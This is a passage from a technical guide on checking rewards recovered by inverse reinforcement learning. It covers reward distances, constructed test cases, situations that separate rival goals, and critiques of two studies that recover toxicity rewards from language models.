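An analyst can use a distance between rewards to check how much a recovered reward depends on choices that can't be determined from the logged data. The easiest check is to refit with a different random seed. If the fitted rewards differ only by shaping, their distance in the original environment is 0, even when their values look unrelated.

Alternative normalisations need to be compared outside the world where the log was recorded, because any two anchors that fit the log exactly give rewards at distance 0 in that world. For example, from the same log, an analyst who sets "stay" to 0 recovers the true reward, and one who sets "go" to 0 recovers the advantage reward. The distance between these rewards is 0 in the original world but 0.67 in the swapped world if both are stored by action. The first reward then no longer matches the true reward either,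 because it gives 1 for "go" in M, which now means waiting there.

The rewards fitted earlier to the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with "stay" at 0, show the effect of the assumed discount factor γ̂. At the true discount factor of 0.9, the rewards fitted with γ̂ = 0, 0.5 and 0.99 are at distances of 0.36, 0.19 and 0.04 from the true reward. An analyst who doesn't know the true reward can still compute the distances between the fits, and would see that very short horizons give a noticeably different reward.

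Agreement between fits is weaker evidence than disagreement. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned with different methods or data, and argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but fits that share a wrong anchor will agree no matter how many there are.

### Constructed cases

An analyst can also build situations by hand and see how the reward changes, for example by replacing the laptop with a steel pan. Shaping can raise or lower the reward in any single state, but it shifts by the same amount the returns of all runs that begin in the same state and continue to the end of the episode, so comparing those returns is safer.

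Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to show how an error can go unnoticed when the test data don't cover it. Mirage equals the true maze reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random transitions, and an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Good demonstrations are the kind of data least likely to reveal such an error, so the constructed cases should include places that a competent demonstrator avoids.

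### Situations that separate rival goals

The strongest test places an agent where the recovered goal and a plausible rival require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines such situations precisely. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal, and uses "level" to mean one configuration of an environment, such as one maze layout.

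- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C.

One example is a mouse that should find cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" can lead to the same behaviour when the cheese is in the corner, but they lead to different behaviour when it is moved. In the three-state example, the original world is non-distinguishing for the true reward and the advantage reward. The swapped world is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9 if the advantage reward is stored by action.

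These definitions come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer has a reward for the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward is reliable in distinguishing levels and that the agent can train there. An offline analyst has neither, but can still apply the definitions to pairs of candidate rewards:

1. List the rewards that fit the log about equally well, including ones suggested by people who know the task.
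2. In each available situation, plan with one candidate and score the plan with another, then exchange their roles. Both directions are necessary because the definitions treat the two goals differently.
3. Choose the situations with the largest losses, train an agent there on the recovered reward, and have someone who knows the intended goal judge the result.

If nobody can run or judge new behaviour, the analyst can hold back the logged runs in which the candidate goals predict different decisions and fit the reward to the rest. Predicting the held-back runs is then a much stronger test. The analyst should report the result on these runs separately, because averaging it with results on other runs would hide it. If only 1 per cent of held-out decisions separate two goals, choosing the wrong one can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a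 similar result for training, where an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal if the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough.

### Language models trained on a known reward

Researchers can check IRL directly by training a system on a known reward and then trying to recover that reward from its behaviour. Two recent studies did this with language models. Both used reinforcement learning, with a reward from a toxicity classifier, to make the model's text less toxic.

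*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) fitted a linear reward to each of two small models' internal representations of texts, so that non-toxic texts scored higher than toxic ones. The models had 70 million and 410 million parameters. The paper reports that the recovered rewards matched the dataset's labels for 84 and 88.5 per cent of texts. The error rates in its appendix imply lower figures for the balanced test set, about 75 and 85 per cent.

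Agreement with the training reward is the more relevant measure, and it was only 72 per cent for the larger model. A failed fit that classified every text as non-toxic agreed with the training reward 64 per cent of the time. In 14.6 per cent of cases, the recovered reward matched the label and the training reward did not. These cases are errors if the aim is to find out what the training rewarded, though Joselowitz and colleagues count them in the recovered reward's favour. From the description of the data, the successful fits seem to have used labelled sentences as stand-ins for the outputs of a perfectly trained model, which would explain why the recovered reward followed the labels.

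When training had barely changed the model's toxicity, the recovered rewards were close to useless, with 50 per cent accuracy for the smaller model. The model's behaviour may have contained little information about the training reward for any method to recover.

Joselowitz and colleagues also tested constructed cases, which revealed differences that overall accuracy would not have shown. Deleting an insult from one sentence raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The larger model's recovered reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27, which still counts as toxic, while the smaller model's recovered reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

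Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and treated a whole reply as one action. With no next state, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, and their reward excludes this by depending on the reply alone. They paired replies to the same prompt from the model before and after training, and set the probability of preferring the trained model's reply o⁺ to the earlier reply o⁻ at

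1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])).

They estimated a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward instead of a single reward. The average reward ranked the trained model's reply higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for the largest. In a second task, which used a helpfulness model as the training reward, it did so in about 73 per cent of pairs for both sizes. These results test how well the recovered reward predicts behaviour, not whether it agrees with the training reward. The reported calibration is also hard to interpret. If predictions favour the wrong reply in a quarter of pairs, their mean squared error can't be below about 0.06, but the paper gives 0.05, which must come from different or rescaled predictions.

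Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five batches and used the result of each batch as the starting belief for the next. Accuracy was 0.752, compared with 0.760 for a single round, but the estimated uncertainty was far smaller, which they interpret as reduced ambiguity. However, exact Bayesian inference gives the same final distribution whether or not the data are split into batches, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation they used. A narrow distribution can also centre on the wrong reward if the features or the behavioural model are wrong.

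Their retraining test exposed a fault that was hard to see in the accuracy figures. A model trained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later batches wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

In both studies, the researchers knew which property to look for, and their method relied on comparison with examples of behaviour without the training. An analyst of an unknown system may lack these advantages. The limitations that Bou and colleagues list include the linear reward, the fixed features and the use of a classifier as the true reward. A harder test would include replies that quote an insult to criticise it, which would distinguish a reward for avoiding rude words from one for avoiding hostility.

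### When there is no true reward to compare with

When the true reward is unknown, nobody can compute a recovered reward's distance from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for the true reward from a larger set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, any candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. The analyst still has to justify the value of ε.

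The analyst can also test the fitting procedure on simulated data. They choose a known reward, simulate a demonstrator who pursues it, and produce a log with the same size and coverage as the real one. They then run the whole procedure on this log and measure how far the recovered reward is from the known one. If the procedure fails, it can't be trusted with this amount of data. Success is less conclusive, because the simulated demonstrator follows the assumed behavioural model and the real one may not.

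### What to report

A recovered reward is hard to judge without knowing the choices made in recovering it. The table lists what a report should state, with entries for the three-state world and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Who produced the log, and which actions are rare | One demonstrator, who chose "stay" in 29 per cent of visits to S and 27 per cent of visits to M |
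| Behavioural model | Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 |
| Dynamics and assumed discount factor | Known effects of both actions; γ̂ = 0.9 |
| Normalisation, and any penalty used in the fit | "Stay" has a reward of 0; no penalty |
| Recovered reward, and how it is stored | 1 for entering G, otherwise 0; stored by transition |
| Rival rewards that fit equally well | A cost for waiting; a cost for each step that doesn't enter G |
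| Sensitivity to the assumed discount factor | The reward fitted with γ̂ = 0.5 is 0.19 away |
| Situations that would separate the rivals | An exit from S that ends the run with a reward of 0 |
| Tests passed, and where | Prediction and retraining in the original world only |
| Uses that the evidence supports | Planning in the original world; elsewhere only if waiting really is worth 0 to the demonstrator |
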